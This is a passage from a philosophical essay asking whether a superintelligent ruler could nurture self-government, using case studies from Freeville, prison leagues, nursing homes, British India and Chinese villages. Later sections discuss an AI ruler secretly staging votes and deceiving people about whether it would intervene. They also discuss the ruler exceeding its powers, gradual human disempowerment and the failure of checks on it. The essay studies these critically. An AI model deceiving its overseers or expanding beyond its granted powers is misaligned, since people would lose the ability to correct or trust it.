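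The evidence that the republic developed anyone's capacities comes largely from people who believed in it. George Junior Republic, the sister institution in Pennsylvania, explains that George meant to teach self-government, self-control and responsible behaviour by giving young people the powers and duties of citizens. Testing whether he succeeded would mean following former citizens into adult life and comparing them with similar children who had gone to an ordinary school or reformatory. Even if the Freeville children did better, the reason might be regular meals or getting out of the slums.

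### From Freeville to Sing Sing

One of George's supporters was Thomas Mott Osborne, a manufacturer and former mayor of Auburn, New York. The Cayuga Museum reports that he thought the self-government that had worked for the republic's teenagers could also work for adults. In 1913 he became chairman of a state commission on prison reform and spent about a week as a prisoner in Auburn's penitentiary to see what it was like.

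The Mutual Welfare League grew out of that visit. Miskell's *Why Auburn?* describes it as a way for prisoners to take on "a portion of their own government". The prisoners voted to do so, wrote a constitution and elected representatives from each workshop. The league organised sports and classes, and a court of prisoners punished minor offences.

The league made real decisions, but about fairly small matters, since it could not release anyone. Its members were probably more accountable than most politicians, because a prisoner who had punished another man might have to work beside him the next day.

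In December 1914 Osborne became warden of Sing Sing and started a league there too. Guards and prisoners soon supported it, though some prisoners who had lived comfortably under the old regime did not. The serious opposition came from outside the prison. According to Infoplease's *Osborne, Thomas Mott*, the programme aroused political hostility, and Osborne stood trial for misconduct. The court acquitted him, but he resigned.

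Mill expected a liberal despot to quarrel with his own subjects, but Osborne and most of the prisoners were on the same side, and the threat came from people with power over Osborne. The prisoners could therefore lose him however well they used the powers he gave them. A superintelligent ruler would have no one above it, but its subjects would also depend on one superior's continued goodwill.

Reformers of the period claimed at least as much as Mill did, holding that a prison could rehabilitate its inmates if, and only if, it taught them to be honest, self-governing citizens. Later admirers have judged the leagues effective both for managing prisons and for educating citizens. Good order inside a prison is weak evidence that the leagues educated citizens, because prisoners have reason to behave well if they could lose the league and its privileges by misbehaving. Better evidence would come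 from comparing their behaviour after release with that of men from prisons that had no league.

### Two floors of a nursing home

In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin tested an idea close to Mill's premise that unused faculties decay. They suspected that many people in nursing homes were frail partly because they lived in a "virtually decision-free environment", and that some of the damage could be reversed.

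World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* describes an experiment on two floors with similar residents in Hamden, Connecticut. Langer and Rodin randomly assigned a treatment to each floor. The administrator then called a meeting in each floor's lounge. She emphasised the residents' responsibility for themselves on the fourth floor and the staff's responsibility for them on the second.

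Eighteen months later, nurses' ratings and measures of health and mortality suggested that the residents who were told about their own responsibility were still benefiting. If so, the result is remarkable, because the treatment was so slight.

But the evidence is thin. Results were available for only 45 people, with 51 per cent non-response. The randomisation was also weaker than it seems, because it assigned two floors rather than individuals, making the effective sample size two. If the fourth floor had a livelier nurse or escaped a bout of flu, its residents would have done better regardless of what the administrator said.

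The best-known result, on mortality, is especially fragile in a group this small. If one floor supplied 22 of the residents, a single death would change its death rate by more than four percentage points. Two or three deaths from unrelated causes could create or erase a large difference.

The residents were also making decisions about their own daily lives, so the experiment provides little evidence about public spirit or the ability to judge public questions. It is more relevant to the habit of acting, since people who have stopped expecting to decide anything may become more active when told that decisions are theirs. Because so much of the treatment was a talk, any benefit may have come partly from residents' belief that they had more control rather than from actually having it. If the talk had promised control they did not have, it would have been pseudo-participation.

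*Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* describes a later study that combined a similar message with actual opportunities to exercise control. The study was even smaller, with 14 residents in each group. It measured perceived competence and self-esteem, which are closer to Mill's concerns than health is, but both are residents' opinions of themselves.

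### Political education in British India

In May 1882 Lord Ripon, the Liberal viceroy of India, issued a resolution on local self-government. He wrote that the measure was "chiefly desirable as an instrument of political and popular education". He did not expect local boards to do the work better at first than British district officers had. He predicted many failures and hoped they would not last long.

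According to the text, reprinted in *Indian Constitutional Documents*, each board would have definite duties and its own funds, including the local rates raised in its area for its own purposes. Officials would normally hold no more than a third of the seats. Ripon wanted each board to cover a small area, so that every member would know the place and care about it. He noted that on the existing district committees, members who lived far away seldom came, and the rest often just endorsed whatever the district officer proposed.

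Ripon feared that official interference, "though well-meant", had practically crushed many earlier attempts, so he wanted officials to control the boards "from without rather than from within". A board would need approval to borrow money, invent a new tax or sell municipal property. The provincial government could set aside particular decisions. If a board grossly and persistently neglected an important duty, the government could also suspend it and appoint other people to do the work until a new board took over. Mill would have let the central government dissolve a council but not replace it with appointees.

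Only seven months earlier, Ripon's government had suggested that the district magistrate should preside over each district committee. Now Ripon thought that if the chief official presided, members had little chance of getting useful training or taking a real interest. He preferred chairmen from outside the government wherever possible. The government would still lend the boards an engineer, but he would work under their direction. A more capable superior could help a town in this way without taking over its decisions.

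Elster would presumably have advised Ripon not to mention the educational aim. But Ripon also gave other reasons. He wrote that district officers were badly overworked and that it was a waste not to use the growing class of educated and public-spirited Indians. The drains had to be looked after anyway, so a board member could attend to them without thinking about his own improvement.

Ripon's predecessor as viceroy, Lord Lytton, attacked the resolution in the House of Lords in April 1883. According to Hansard, he said that no people had ever learned politics from local institutions, or ever would. He argued that England's town corporations and school boards resulted from a political education the country had already received from the course of events. This is a fair challenge to Mill's claims about what people learn from holding parish office.

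Lytton also argued that no speculative benefit, such as political education, could outweigh the harm of bad administration, which in India meant famine, cholera and smallpox. He believed that good administration had to come from above. This argument was awkward for him because he had been viceroy during the great famine of 1876–77, when administration did come from above. His general point still stands, because a learner's mistakes may harm other people, and some kinds of public business are too dangerous to learn on.

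Historians disagree about Ripon's motives. Weinstein (2017), in *Liberalism, Local Government Reform, and Political Education in Great Britain*, argues that Liberals in both Britain and India saw local government as the best and safest way to educate people with growing claims to a share in politics. He contrasts this with the view of Sarvepalli Gopal, who dismissed the resolution as an attempt to conserve British rule by pacifying educated Indians. Ripon could have intended both. Either aim may lead a ruler to set up the same boards, but the ruler's response will differ when the boards ask for more power.

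### What the officials did with it

The resolution left much to the provincial governments, whose officers stood to lose authority. In November 1882 an Irish MP asked about a newspaper report that officials in Bombay were collectively resisting the scheme. According to Hansard, the minister, Lord Hartington, replied that he had no reason to think they were.

Later figures suggest that many officials kept control by staying in the chair. The government of India published these in 1918, from statistics about two years old for the rural boards:

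| Local body | Number | With an elected chairman from outside the government |
|---|---|---|
| Municipalities | About 700 | About a third |
| District boards | 191 | 13 |
| Boards below district level | 525 | 41 |

All but one of the 13 district boards were in the Central Provinces. So 34 years after Ripon had argued that members learned little under an official chairman, nearly every district board in the rest of British India still had one. The historian Hugh Tinker describes the same pattern. His *Local government in India and Burma, 1908 to 1937* (1951) treats the early period as one in which district officers directed public services. *The Foundations of Local Self-government in India, Pakistan and Burma* (1967) covers the change from "close tutelage" to control by Indian ministers and freer local authorities.

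An override can cancel a grant of power without repealing it, as happened with municipal taxes in India. In 1915 the government of India broadly agreed that municipalities should set their own taxes within legal limits, but it let any provincial government that disliked the idea keep the power to vary any tax. In a 1918 resolution, it admitted that this exception made the principle practically worthless, and told the provinces to drop the exception where boards had substantial elected majorities. The resolution also repeated that the first object of local self-government was to train people, that boards' authority should be "real and not nominal", and that they should learn from their mistakes. The government was still giving this instruction after 36 years, presumably because it had not been carried out.

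Indians did not always press for more control of the boards. About a third of municipalities had elected an official as their chairman. In Bihar and Orissa and in the Punjab, the government tried to increase the number of elected chairmen, but some municipalities refused. Perhaps members thought a chairman with government authority would get more done, or did not want the work themselves. In 1915 the government also complained of widespread indifference, sectarian hostility, and gentlemen who would not put up with the trouble and expense of an election.

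That indifference fits both Mill's premise about motivation and the opposing view that Indians were naturally apathetic. Many district officers had told Ripon that Indians did not care about self-government. He replied that nobody had yet given it a fair trial, and doubted that members had enough reason to spend their time on public business. By 1915 boards still had little money, and the average municipality's income was about £4,700 a year. Only about 6 per cent of the population could vote in municipal elections, compared with some 16 per cent in England. Both theories predict apathy under these conditions, and their predictions would differ only for boards with real power.

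In 1915 the government reported "definite and satisfactory evidence" of a growing feeling of good citizenship, especially in the towns. But it was assessing its own policy, and it credited much of the change to the spread of schooling. Separating the effect of self-government from that of schooling would have required a comparison of towns with similar schools, some with independent boards and some with an official in charge.

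### Elected village leaders in China

*The Rise and Fall of Local Elections in China* (Martinez-Bravo, Padró i Miquel and colleagues, 2022) argues that autocrats allow local elections when they have too few capable officials to supervise the countryside, and that the Chinese state introduced village elections for this reason. Villagers know whether their leader is lazy or corrupt, and an election lets them act on that knowledge, so the state doesn't have to find out for itself.

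The drawback for the state is that an elected leader has to please the villagers. Suppose the county wants a village to repair its irrigation ditches and give up land for a factory. An appointed leader whom nobody inspects might neglect the ditches. An elected leader will probably repair them but resist giving up the land. Once the county has enough inspectors, it can appoint a leader who will do both, so it no longer gains much from an election.

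Martinez-Bravo and colleagues tested this account with data on reforms, policies and actual power in villages over almost four decades. *Why Did China Experiment with and then Abandon Village Elections?*, a brief from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, summarises the results. Elected leaders spent more on roads and irrigation. They also curbed two unpopular practices, the seizure of land and the enforcement of the one-child policy. As China grew richer, the state expanded its bureaucracy and gradually restricted the elected leaders' authority.

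Villages lost more autonomy when regional governments had more resources, but remote villages lost less. This supports the explanation, because distant villages are harder to supervise even for a government with money. But remote villages also differ from those near cities in other ways, including demand for their land.

Of these cases, China is the clearest example of what can happen when people use delegated powers against a superior's wishes. Village leaders had enough influence to obstruct policies that mattered to the state. The state then took back some of that influence, which it could do without ending elections by leaving elected leaders with less to decide. In an earlier version of the paper, Martinez-Bravo and colleagues ask why the government "systematically undermined" village governments twenty years after introducing them.

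The better roads are good evidence that elections protect villagers' interests, which is the other traditional argument for self-government, but they do not show that villagers became better citizens. Martinez-Bravo and colleagues also found that elections improved the selection of officials, and officials who want to keep their posts have reason to please voters. Both effects could appear at the first election, before anyone had time to learn much. Farmers need no political education to tell whether there is water in the ditch. Evidence for the educative argument would be, for example, that villagers chose more wisely at their fifth election than at their first, or began to organise repairs without waiting for the leader.

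The theory gives little reason to expect that a superintelligent ruler would delegate for practical reasons. The Chinese state gave villages power while it needed their knowledge, but a ruler that already knew local conditions in detail would lack this reason from the start.

### Withdrawn, outgrown or left half-finished

Mill predicted that a despot who let people manage their own affairs would have to give way to them or take the powers back. China is the better example of taking them back, though the state did so gradually, becoming less willing to share power as its own administration grew stronger. This is consistent with the suspicion raised earlier that the outcome depends on whether the people can force the ruler to yield.

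India looks more like a case in which the rulers gave way. Lytton, who opposed Ripon's resolution, had foreseen this. He thought any reader would take the resolution to mean that the British would leave once they had trained Indians to replace them, and that it would raise hopes nobody could satisfy. He agreed with Mill that political education makes people harder to rule, but unlike Mill, he considered that a reason not to provide it.

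In 1916 a speaker at the Indian National Congress made a similar point to a receptive audience. *History of The Indian Nationalist Government* reports that he argued British despotism had worked towards its own overthrow by educating the people, introducing local self-government and admitting elected members to higher councils. In August 1917 the British government announced it would gradually develop self-governing institutions, with responsible government as the eventual goal.

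The boards may have contributed to this by giving some Indians experience of office and everyone a precedent to cite. But Banglapedia's *Montagu-Chelmsford Report* attributes the announcement to India's services in the First World War, a 1916 agreement between Hindu and Muslim politicians at Lucknow, and growing pressure from nationalists. Many of the nationalists came from the same educated class that Ripon hoped to use on the boards, and they might have demanded power even if they had never sat on one.

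The change was also slow. The announcement came 35 years after Ripon's resolution, and independence came another 30 years later. Mill gives no timetable, so his prediction is consistent with almost any delay. But someone who joined a district board in 1882 could easily have spent the rest of their life under an arrangement that was unstable in Mill's sense.

In those years, the government neither abolished most district boards nor let them govern, an outcome that Mill's dilemma does not cover. An official presided, members attended or stayed away, and higher authorities kept recommending more independence. Nothing forced the government to choose, perhaps because the boards had too little power for anyone to fight over. The same outcome seems likely when a ruler grants control only over minor matters such as park benches.

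Participants in the American cases put less pressure on the superior because most of them expected to leave. Citizens of Freeville who resented the adults' control would be free of it at 21, and most prisoners would eventually go home. Like the Norwegian pupils, they had less reason to demand permanent power than Indian townspeople or Chinese villagers did. People under a permanent ruler would not have a similar exit to wait for.

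In India and China, the extent of self-government seems to have depended more on what the ruler needed from the people than on how well they had governed themselves. Britain promised India more self-government during a world war, when it wanted Indian help. The Chinese state restricted elected village leaders after finding that it could manage without them, although they had been doing a good job by the villagers' standards.

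## What a superintelligent ruler could offer

The British and Chinese governments gave people powers partly because they could not easily govern without those people's help. A superintelligent ruler would not need anyone's help, so it would presumably delegate for the people's own sake. It could also help them far more than any earlier ruler could, but help on that scale has its own problems.

### How help can get in the way

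In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Yudkowsky asks how a much stronger agent could help weaker ones without stopping them from living by their own strength. For him, living by their own strength means that people can steer their own futures and partly understand how their actions lead to results. Human helpers leave plenty for others to do, but some parents still help their children so much that the children never become strong. A child with a hundred-million-dollar trust fund still has things to do, but little need to do them.

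Yudkowsky thinks help can harm people in two ways. The helper may control outcomes so thoroughly that they no longer depend on what people choose. Or people may believe the help is so reliable that they feel no pressure to use their own strength.

His example of the first is an AI whose goal is for someone to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will make $999,750 by herself, so it gives her $250 and leaves. On one view, she earned 99.975 per cent of the money, and if she had stayed in bed after the AI left, she would have had only $250. On the other view, her work made no difference to the total, because if she had been going to stay in bed, the AI would have predicted it and given her the whole million.

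The second view implies that a much bigger gift could interfere less. The table compares topping her up to $1,000,000 with giving her $1,000,000 whatever she earns:

| Her own earnings | Total with the top-up | Total with the flat gift |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $2,200,000 |

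With the top-up, her work doesn't change how much she ends up with until she earns more than a million, while with the flat gift she keeps every dollar she earns on top of it. Yudkowsky adds that the flat gift would be no better than the top-up if the AI had chosen it so that she would end up with exactly $1,999,750. He admits that it is strange to care how a helper reached its decision as well as what it did. A commenter on the essay suggests the simpler test of asking what the AI would have done if she had worked harder or less hard.

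A ruler that promised the river town it would never lose more than three houses in a generation would be topping up the town. Giving every town the same pumps and then leaving the towns alone would be a flat gift.

The two harms affect development differently. If the woman never learns about the top-up, she works just as hard and probably gets better at her job. She has less control over her life than she thinks, but her capacities may not suffer. They would suffer if the top-up hid her mistakes, as it would in a town where good and bad budgets always turned out equally well. The second harm is the loss of incentive that the rescue model describes, and it depends entirely on what people believe.

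Yudkowsky's tentative solution is a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for people to understand and use, in which no god meddles further. He says people will pray to anything that resembles a god, but nobody prays to gravity to spare their aeroplane, because gravity does not adapt to individuals. He compares such rules to court precedent, which people can plan around even though a fresh decision might be better in a particular case.

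In the river town, the ruler might permanently limit how fast flood water rises, so that people could always escape on foot. Floods would still ruin houses, so the wall would still be worth considering, and residents would gain nothing by pleading for an exception.

Another commenter objects that the rules people want may be so complicated that only something intelligent could apply them. This seems right for a rule such as "nobody suffers from a neighbour's negligence", which needs a judge. People can often predict human judges because they think in similar ways, but a superintelligent judge would be harder to predict. Stable rules are therefore better suited to floods than to disputes between people, which make up much of politics. Yudkowsky also does not claim that living under such rules would make anyone a better citizen.

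### What Bostrom and Danaher claim for play

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a "post-instrumental" condition in which no practical purpose requires human effort. According to Hammerton's (2024) review, the book treats job loss as a fairly superficial problem. The deeper problem is that people would not need effort even to improve themselves. Tiny robots could exercise their bodies while they slept, and an AI could edit new skills into their brains.

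If a ruler could install practical judgement overnight, nobody would need to practise on anything, real or staged. That could undermine both Mill's argument and the reply to it, since both assume that faculties grow by exercise. It is much less clear that public spirit installed this way would be the person's own. Yudkowsky prefers to change people's environments before changing people themselves, and a ruler that agreed with him would still need to offer them practice.

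According to Hammerton, Bostrom suggests a culture of leisure in which people enjoy hobbies, arts and games while developing their "virtues and potentialities". Where effort is entirely redundant, AI could supply "artificial purpose" by designing challenges that use people's abilities. Other people can supply purpose too. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes a scheme in which one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climb matters to somebody. The reviewer finds this gimmicky and suggests that playing for a community that cares about the result would be more natural. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024), another review, says that much of Bostrom's book is about how social interaction could provide purpose.

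Political disputes might also provide it, but Astral Codex Ten notes that the book barely discusses politics. In Hammerton's account, Bostrom also argues that people might find meaning by loving and appreciating what is good, without producing any of it. Perhaps people could find meaning that way, but Mill wanted them to act.

*In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher 2019) recommends withdrawing from work into a life of games, family and friendship. Danaher worries that machines capable of ending work would also take over science and charity, so that the good done in those fields would no longer come from what people do. Games avoid this problem because nothing outside them depends on the result. He adds to Suits's definition that a game must be trivial, meaning that it serves no larger purpose and the players know it. The skills, friendships and disappointments in it are still real.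 In such a life, people achieve things by performing skillfully, as a chess master or a cabinetmaker does, and they do it for love of the activity.

Danaher says slightly more about self-government. He draws on Hannah Arendt, who valued acting among other people above labour, and suggests that people without jobs would have more time for politics, as the leisured classes of Greece and Rome did. But more time would not necessarily make them good at it. The suggestion also fits awkwardly with his willingness to leave inequality and suffering largely to machines, since much of politics is about both.

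He also follows Alasdair MacIntyre in holding that virtues make sense only within a particular activity. On this view, someone can be a courageous soldier or a courageous footballer, but not simply courageous. If so, a person who excels at council games has the virtues of a council-game player, which may or may not benefit a real council. Neither philosopher claims that a life of play would prepare people to govern themselves, so a ruler could not cite either in support of that claim.

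### The five arrangements under this ruler

The ruler would give up almost nothing by offering people *games*, and it could make very good ones. Astral Codex Ten questions whether every contest would stay interesting, because weightlifting would be dull if a computer could tell everyone exactly how much they would lift next year. The ruler would have to withhold some of what it knew. Its games might also be too attractive. Even if the town really did control its own drains, people might skip drainage committee meetings to play.

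The ruler's simulations could include thousands of townspeople who argued, grieved and held grudges. This might fix one of the main weaknesses of existing simulators, which offer little practice with other people. But if the simulated people were detailed enough to suffer, the residents' mistakes would really harm them. If they only seemed to suffer, the residents would have nobody to be public-spirited towards except each other.

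It would also be harder to say what the practice was for. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and firms stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over. The paper applies the term to jobs, but a resident deciding whether to spend ten years of evenings on simulated budgets would face much the same choice.

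An *advisory body* could have more influence than seemed likely at first if it advised on aims rather than facts. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, considers an AI executive that listens to people deliberate and then carries out what they want. The river town's residents may need to argue before they know how many flooded houses are as bad as one patient reaching the doctor too late. If the ruler then uses their answer, they have influenced the result.

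The ruler might predict the residents' answer, as the AI predicted the woman's earnings, and start building the clinic before the meeting. The residents could still reasonably ask it to wait. If it didn't, they would get the same clinic but miss whatever they might have learned from the argument.

The meaning of *autonomy subject to override* would depend heavily on when this ruler stepped in. If it reviewed every decision on its merits, residents would learn to expect a correction. If it instead published a short list of conditions for stepping in, such as a plan that would kill somebody outside the town, the override would work more like one of Yudkowsky's rules, and residents could treat everything else as theirs to decide.

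*Autonomy without override* would require the ruler to stand by while people came to harm, and people would have to believe that it would.

### Whom may it let come to harm?

Eight billion people would fill 1.6 million towns of 5,000. If letting each town govern itself led to one avoidable death per town every ten years, there would be 160,000 such deaths a year. A ruler could agree with everything Mill says about human development and still think that is too many.

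Danaher argues that if self-driving cars were safer than human drivers, it would be wrong to insist on driving oneself and endangering other people, and that the same reasoning could oblige people to leave other tasks to machines. By that reasoning, a town could likewise be wrong to insist on choosing between the wall and the clinic when the ruler would choose better.

Consent answers part of this objection. The Astral Codex Ten review of Deep Utopia discusses the book's passing remarks about zones where utopia does not apply, where somebody could climb Everest with a real risk of death. The reviewer asks what should happen if a climber falls into a crevasse, regrets the choice and begs for rescue. A safe word agreed in advance would solve the problem, but would also remove most of the risk the climber went there for.

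The climber chose to go, but a flood in the river town could drown children, visitors and people who had voted for the wall. Adults who disliked the arrangement might move to a better-protected town, though a child on the low streets could not make that choice.

Luck (2024) argues in *Freedom, AI and God* that a benevolent superior should weigh the harm it could prevent against the freedom it would take away. It should stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding the child slightly too harshly. Luck expects a superintelligence to see the line between such cases more clearly than people do. It would surely be better at predicting the harm, but greater intelligence may not settle the moral question of how much freedom is worth giving up to prevent it.

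Protecting lives but not property would be a sensible compromise. People would probably lose little of their political education, because most local decisions about schools, roads and taxes cause no deaths, and the laboratory evidence suggested that modest real stakes may produce much of the extra effort. But the outvoted residents would still lose their houses. If the ruler allowed this only to educate people, it would be sacrificing those houses for other people's improvement, so it would also need to believe that the town had a right to decide.

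### Promises the ruler could break

In 458 BC the Romans made Cincinnatus dictator for up to six months to handle a military crisis. He ended it in sixteen days and resigned. Rost attributes the success of such appointments partly to other Romans, who expected the dictator to step down and could make him suffer if he did not. A superintelligent ruler would have no equals who could hold it to that expectation.

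Rost considers why such an agent might keep to limits that it could overcome. It might sincerely value them, or a technical barrier might hold however clever it was, although nobody has shown how to build one. It might also conclude that it governs better when people trust it. This last reason has some force for a ruler with 1.6 million towns, because breaking a promise in one would reduce trust in all the others. But the ruler would have to find this reason convincing even in an emergency, such as when people stranded on a roof are calling for a boat.

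Designers might try to build a ruler that could never want to break the promise. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, and points out that fixed motives are dangerous if they are slightly wrong. A ruler that could not want to interfere with a town's drains might let a dam burst because of a badly worded clause. He also wonders whether something that could not form certain desires would be an agent at all. Luck replies convincingly that most people could not form a real desire to torture a child for fun, and they are agents. Such a ruler therefore seems possible in principle, but nobody knows how to make one.

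The residents would also need evidence that the ruler would keep its promise, and the most convincing evidence would be a past disaster in which it had done so.

### If nobody could ever find out

A ruler unwilling to stand by when things went badly might lie, claiming that it would never help and then helping anyway. Yudkowsky says this did not work too well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who ran the American central bank, though he concedes that a superintelligence might deceive people better. He still rejects the deception because people can want to steer their own lives, not merely believe that they do, and an AI that respected their wishes would have to respect that one.

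If development were all that mattered, it would be hard to object to perfectly concealed staging, since residents would try as hard as they would in a real vote. They would think they already governed themselves, so they would not demand self-government, and the quarrel Mill describes between the people and the despot would never start.

Apart from people's wish for real control, the strongest objection is that with concealment this good, they could not tell a kind ruler from a cruel or careless one. The ruler would also have to hide the policy itself, because residents who knew about it would doubt the real votes. It could therefore never ask anyone to agree to the policy.

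People could agree to a milder version. Astral Codex Ten imagines someone tired of perfection who spends a century living as Napoleon, with little or no memory of any earlier life. That person would be deceived, but would have agreed to it beforehand, like office workers who agree to unannounced fire drills. This seems acceptable for adult volunteers, but it would not cover children born inside the staged world, who could not have agreed beforehand.

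### A ruler that does not need the ruled

Mill thought a liberal despot would eventually have to yield or return to plain despotism, and the cases from India and China suggested that the result depends on what the ruler needs. Kulveit and colleagues write that states have relied on people to work, pay taxes, fight and carry out orders, which gave rulers a reason to educate them and extend their rights. Even autocracies had to invest in schools and the rule of law, and according to the paper, this helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies after two generations.

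South Korea and Taiwan are better evidence for Mill's claim that education makes people demand power than his own example of French philosophers taught by Jesuits. But the governments of both countries needed the people who made this demand. A ruler whose workers, police and officials were machines would not need its subjects in this way, and Kulveit and colleagues think such a state might be able to stop unrest before it had any effect.

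The paper compares such states to "rentier states", which live largely on income from oil or other resources. Rentier states depend less on their citizens, who pay little tax and take less part in politics. If that explanation is right, being needed protects people's interests and also helps them maintain the habit of acting. But oil states differ from others in many ways, and the paper uses them as an illustration rather than a test.

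A defender of the ruler could object that *Gradual Disempowerment* is about competing institutions that never had to care about anyone, whereas this ruler means well by definition. That answers the fear that the ruler would neglect people, but it doesn't give them any leverage. If they asked for more self-government, the ruler would decide the outcome of the quarrel that Mill predicted.

The arrangement may also be unstable in the opposite direction from the one Mill expected. Rost describes three ways in which a more capable authority's powers tend to grow, and all three could happen in the river town. After the ruler has handled floods very well for ten years, residents might vote to put it in charge of the clinic, and later the schools. During an epidemic, it might exceed its powers and save so many lives that people approve afterwards. Every boundary could also prove vague, because the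 clinic needs a road, the road affects the drains, and the drains affect the river.

Anticipatory disinvestment would speed this up, because each transfer leaves fewer residents with a reason to learn the work, which makes the next transfer look more sensible. Residents might give their powers away one at a time, for good reasons, until they could no longer use them. Mill's despot, by contrast, had to worry that his subjects would become too capable for him to rule.

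Rost thinks better institutions might prevent some of this, such as a constitution that is hard to change, crisis rules agreed on in advance, and an independent body to judge disputes about boundaries. The constitution would require the ruler to refuse powers that people freely offered it. Human judges on the independent body would have to overrule a ruler that understood every case better than they did.

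A European example shows how much such checks depend on outside support. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected that a proposed European Union law on the right to collective action interfered in national affairs. The European Commission withdrew the proposal, citing a lack of support in the Council, where national governments sit, rather than the parliaments' objection. Rost concludes that the objection succeeded only because the politics already favoured withdrawal. The Commission needed the Council's support, whereas a ruler that needed nobody's support could ignore a similar protest.

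### Is freedom at the ruler's discretion enough?

Pettit holds that even an unused power to interfere is domination. Sparrow builds on this view to argue that people under a superintelligence would be free only if they could check its power, ultimately by overthrowing it. Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would probably dominate people but argues that this need not be bad. He imagines a future humanity, corrupted by luxury, setting out to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten it, and argues that an AI that could stop this would be better than one that could not. He concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as they can have while somebody could still step in for the right reasons.

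Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) reply in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”* that Luck's approach is highly problematic if people understand how the AI works, and more so if they do not.

Most of this dispute is about the value of freedom, but Sparrow briefly makes two psychological claims that bear on development. People who depend on a superior have a strong incentive to pander to it, and they find it harder to make plans while worrying about how it will respond. A town council that spent its meetings guessing what the ruler would approve would be practising obedience, as some members of the district committees in India seem to have done. Sparrow supports the claims by comparing people to pets and to employees whose bosses can interfere with them at whim, which is plausible but does not test them.

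Both problems should be smaller under a ruler that intervened only under published conditions, because residents could plan around the conditions and would gain nothing by flattering the ruler. Limiting itself in this way may be the most useful thing a ruler with a reserve power could do for its subjects' development. Residents would still have to believe that it would keep to the conditions.

Parents are Luck's best example of benign domination. He cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that children could not get the care and intimacy they need if parents had no such power over them, and that parents should dominate them as little as they can. Children usually do become capable people under this arrangement, so living under a power held in reserve does not always stunt people. Luck does not claim that adults are like children. The important difference for development is that children, like learner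 drivers, expect to outgrow the arrangement.

### The more responsibility, the less rule

The reply to Mill therefore faces a dilemma, because the ruler can make the town's responsibility more real only by ruling less. It must stop choosing for the town if the town is to have influence. It must also give up its veto for the town's decisions to be final, and some of its power to protect people for those decisions to have real stakes. If the ruler keeps all its power, people only get practice. If it gives up all its power, they govern themselves and it is no longer a despot.

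The defender's best answer is that the dilemma applies to each matter separately, so the ruler could have full authority over some matters while people had full responsibility for others. Rost defines a bounded superintelligent authority in roughly this way, as one that handles a specified field, such as monitoring threats to human survival or checking compliance with treaties, while lower institutions keep full authority over everything else. The ruler might prevent wars and pandemics while the river town ran its own schools, clinic and taxes.

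I think this answer mostly succeeds. It removes the contradiction, keeps the deadliest problems away from learners, and fits Mill's belief that people can learn a great deal from local affairs. However, Rost's definition also lets human institutions suspend or dissolve the authority, and requires them to renew it periodically. A ruler with final authority accepts neither condition, so only its own restraint would keep it within its field. The field left to people would also have to include things that able people care about, not just minor matters like park benches.

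The flood wall shows how difficult it is to separate local decisions from the ruler's. Because the wall would push water onto farms downstream, the ruler could reasonably claim that the decision was not local. But the town can afford only one of its two projects, so a ruler that ordered the wall would also have decided against the clinic. It could instead make a general rule that any town which floods its neighbours must pay for the damage, and leave the choice to the residents. They would then have to work out the wall's full cost, and someone would have to talk to the farmers.
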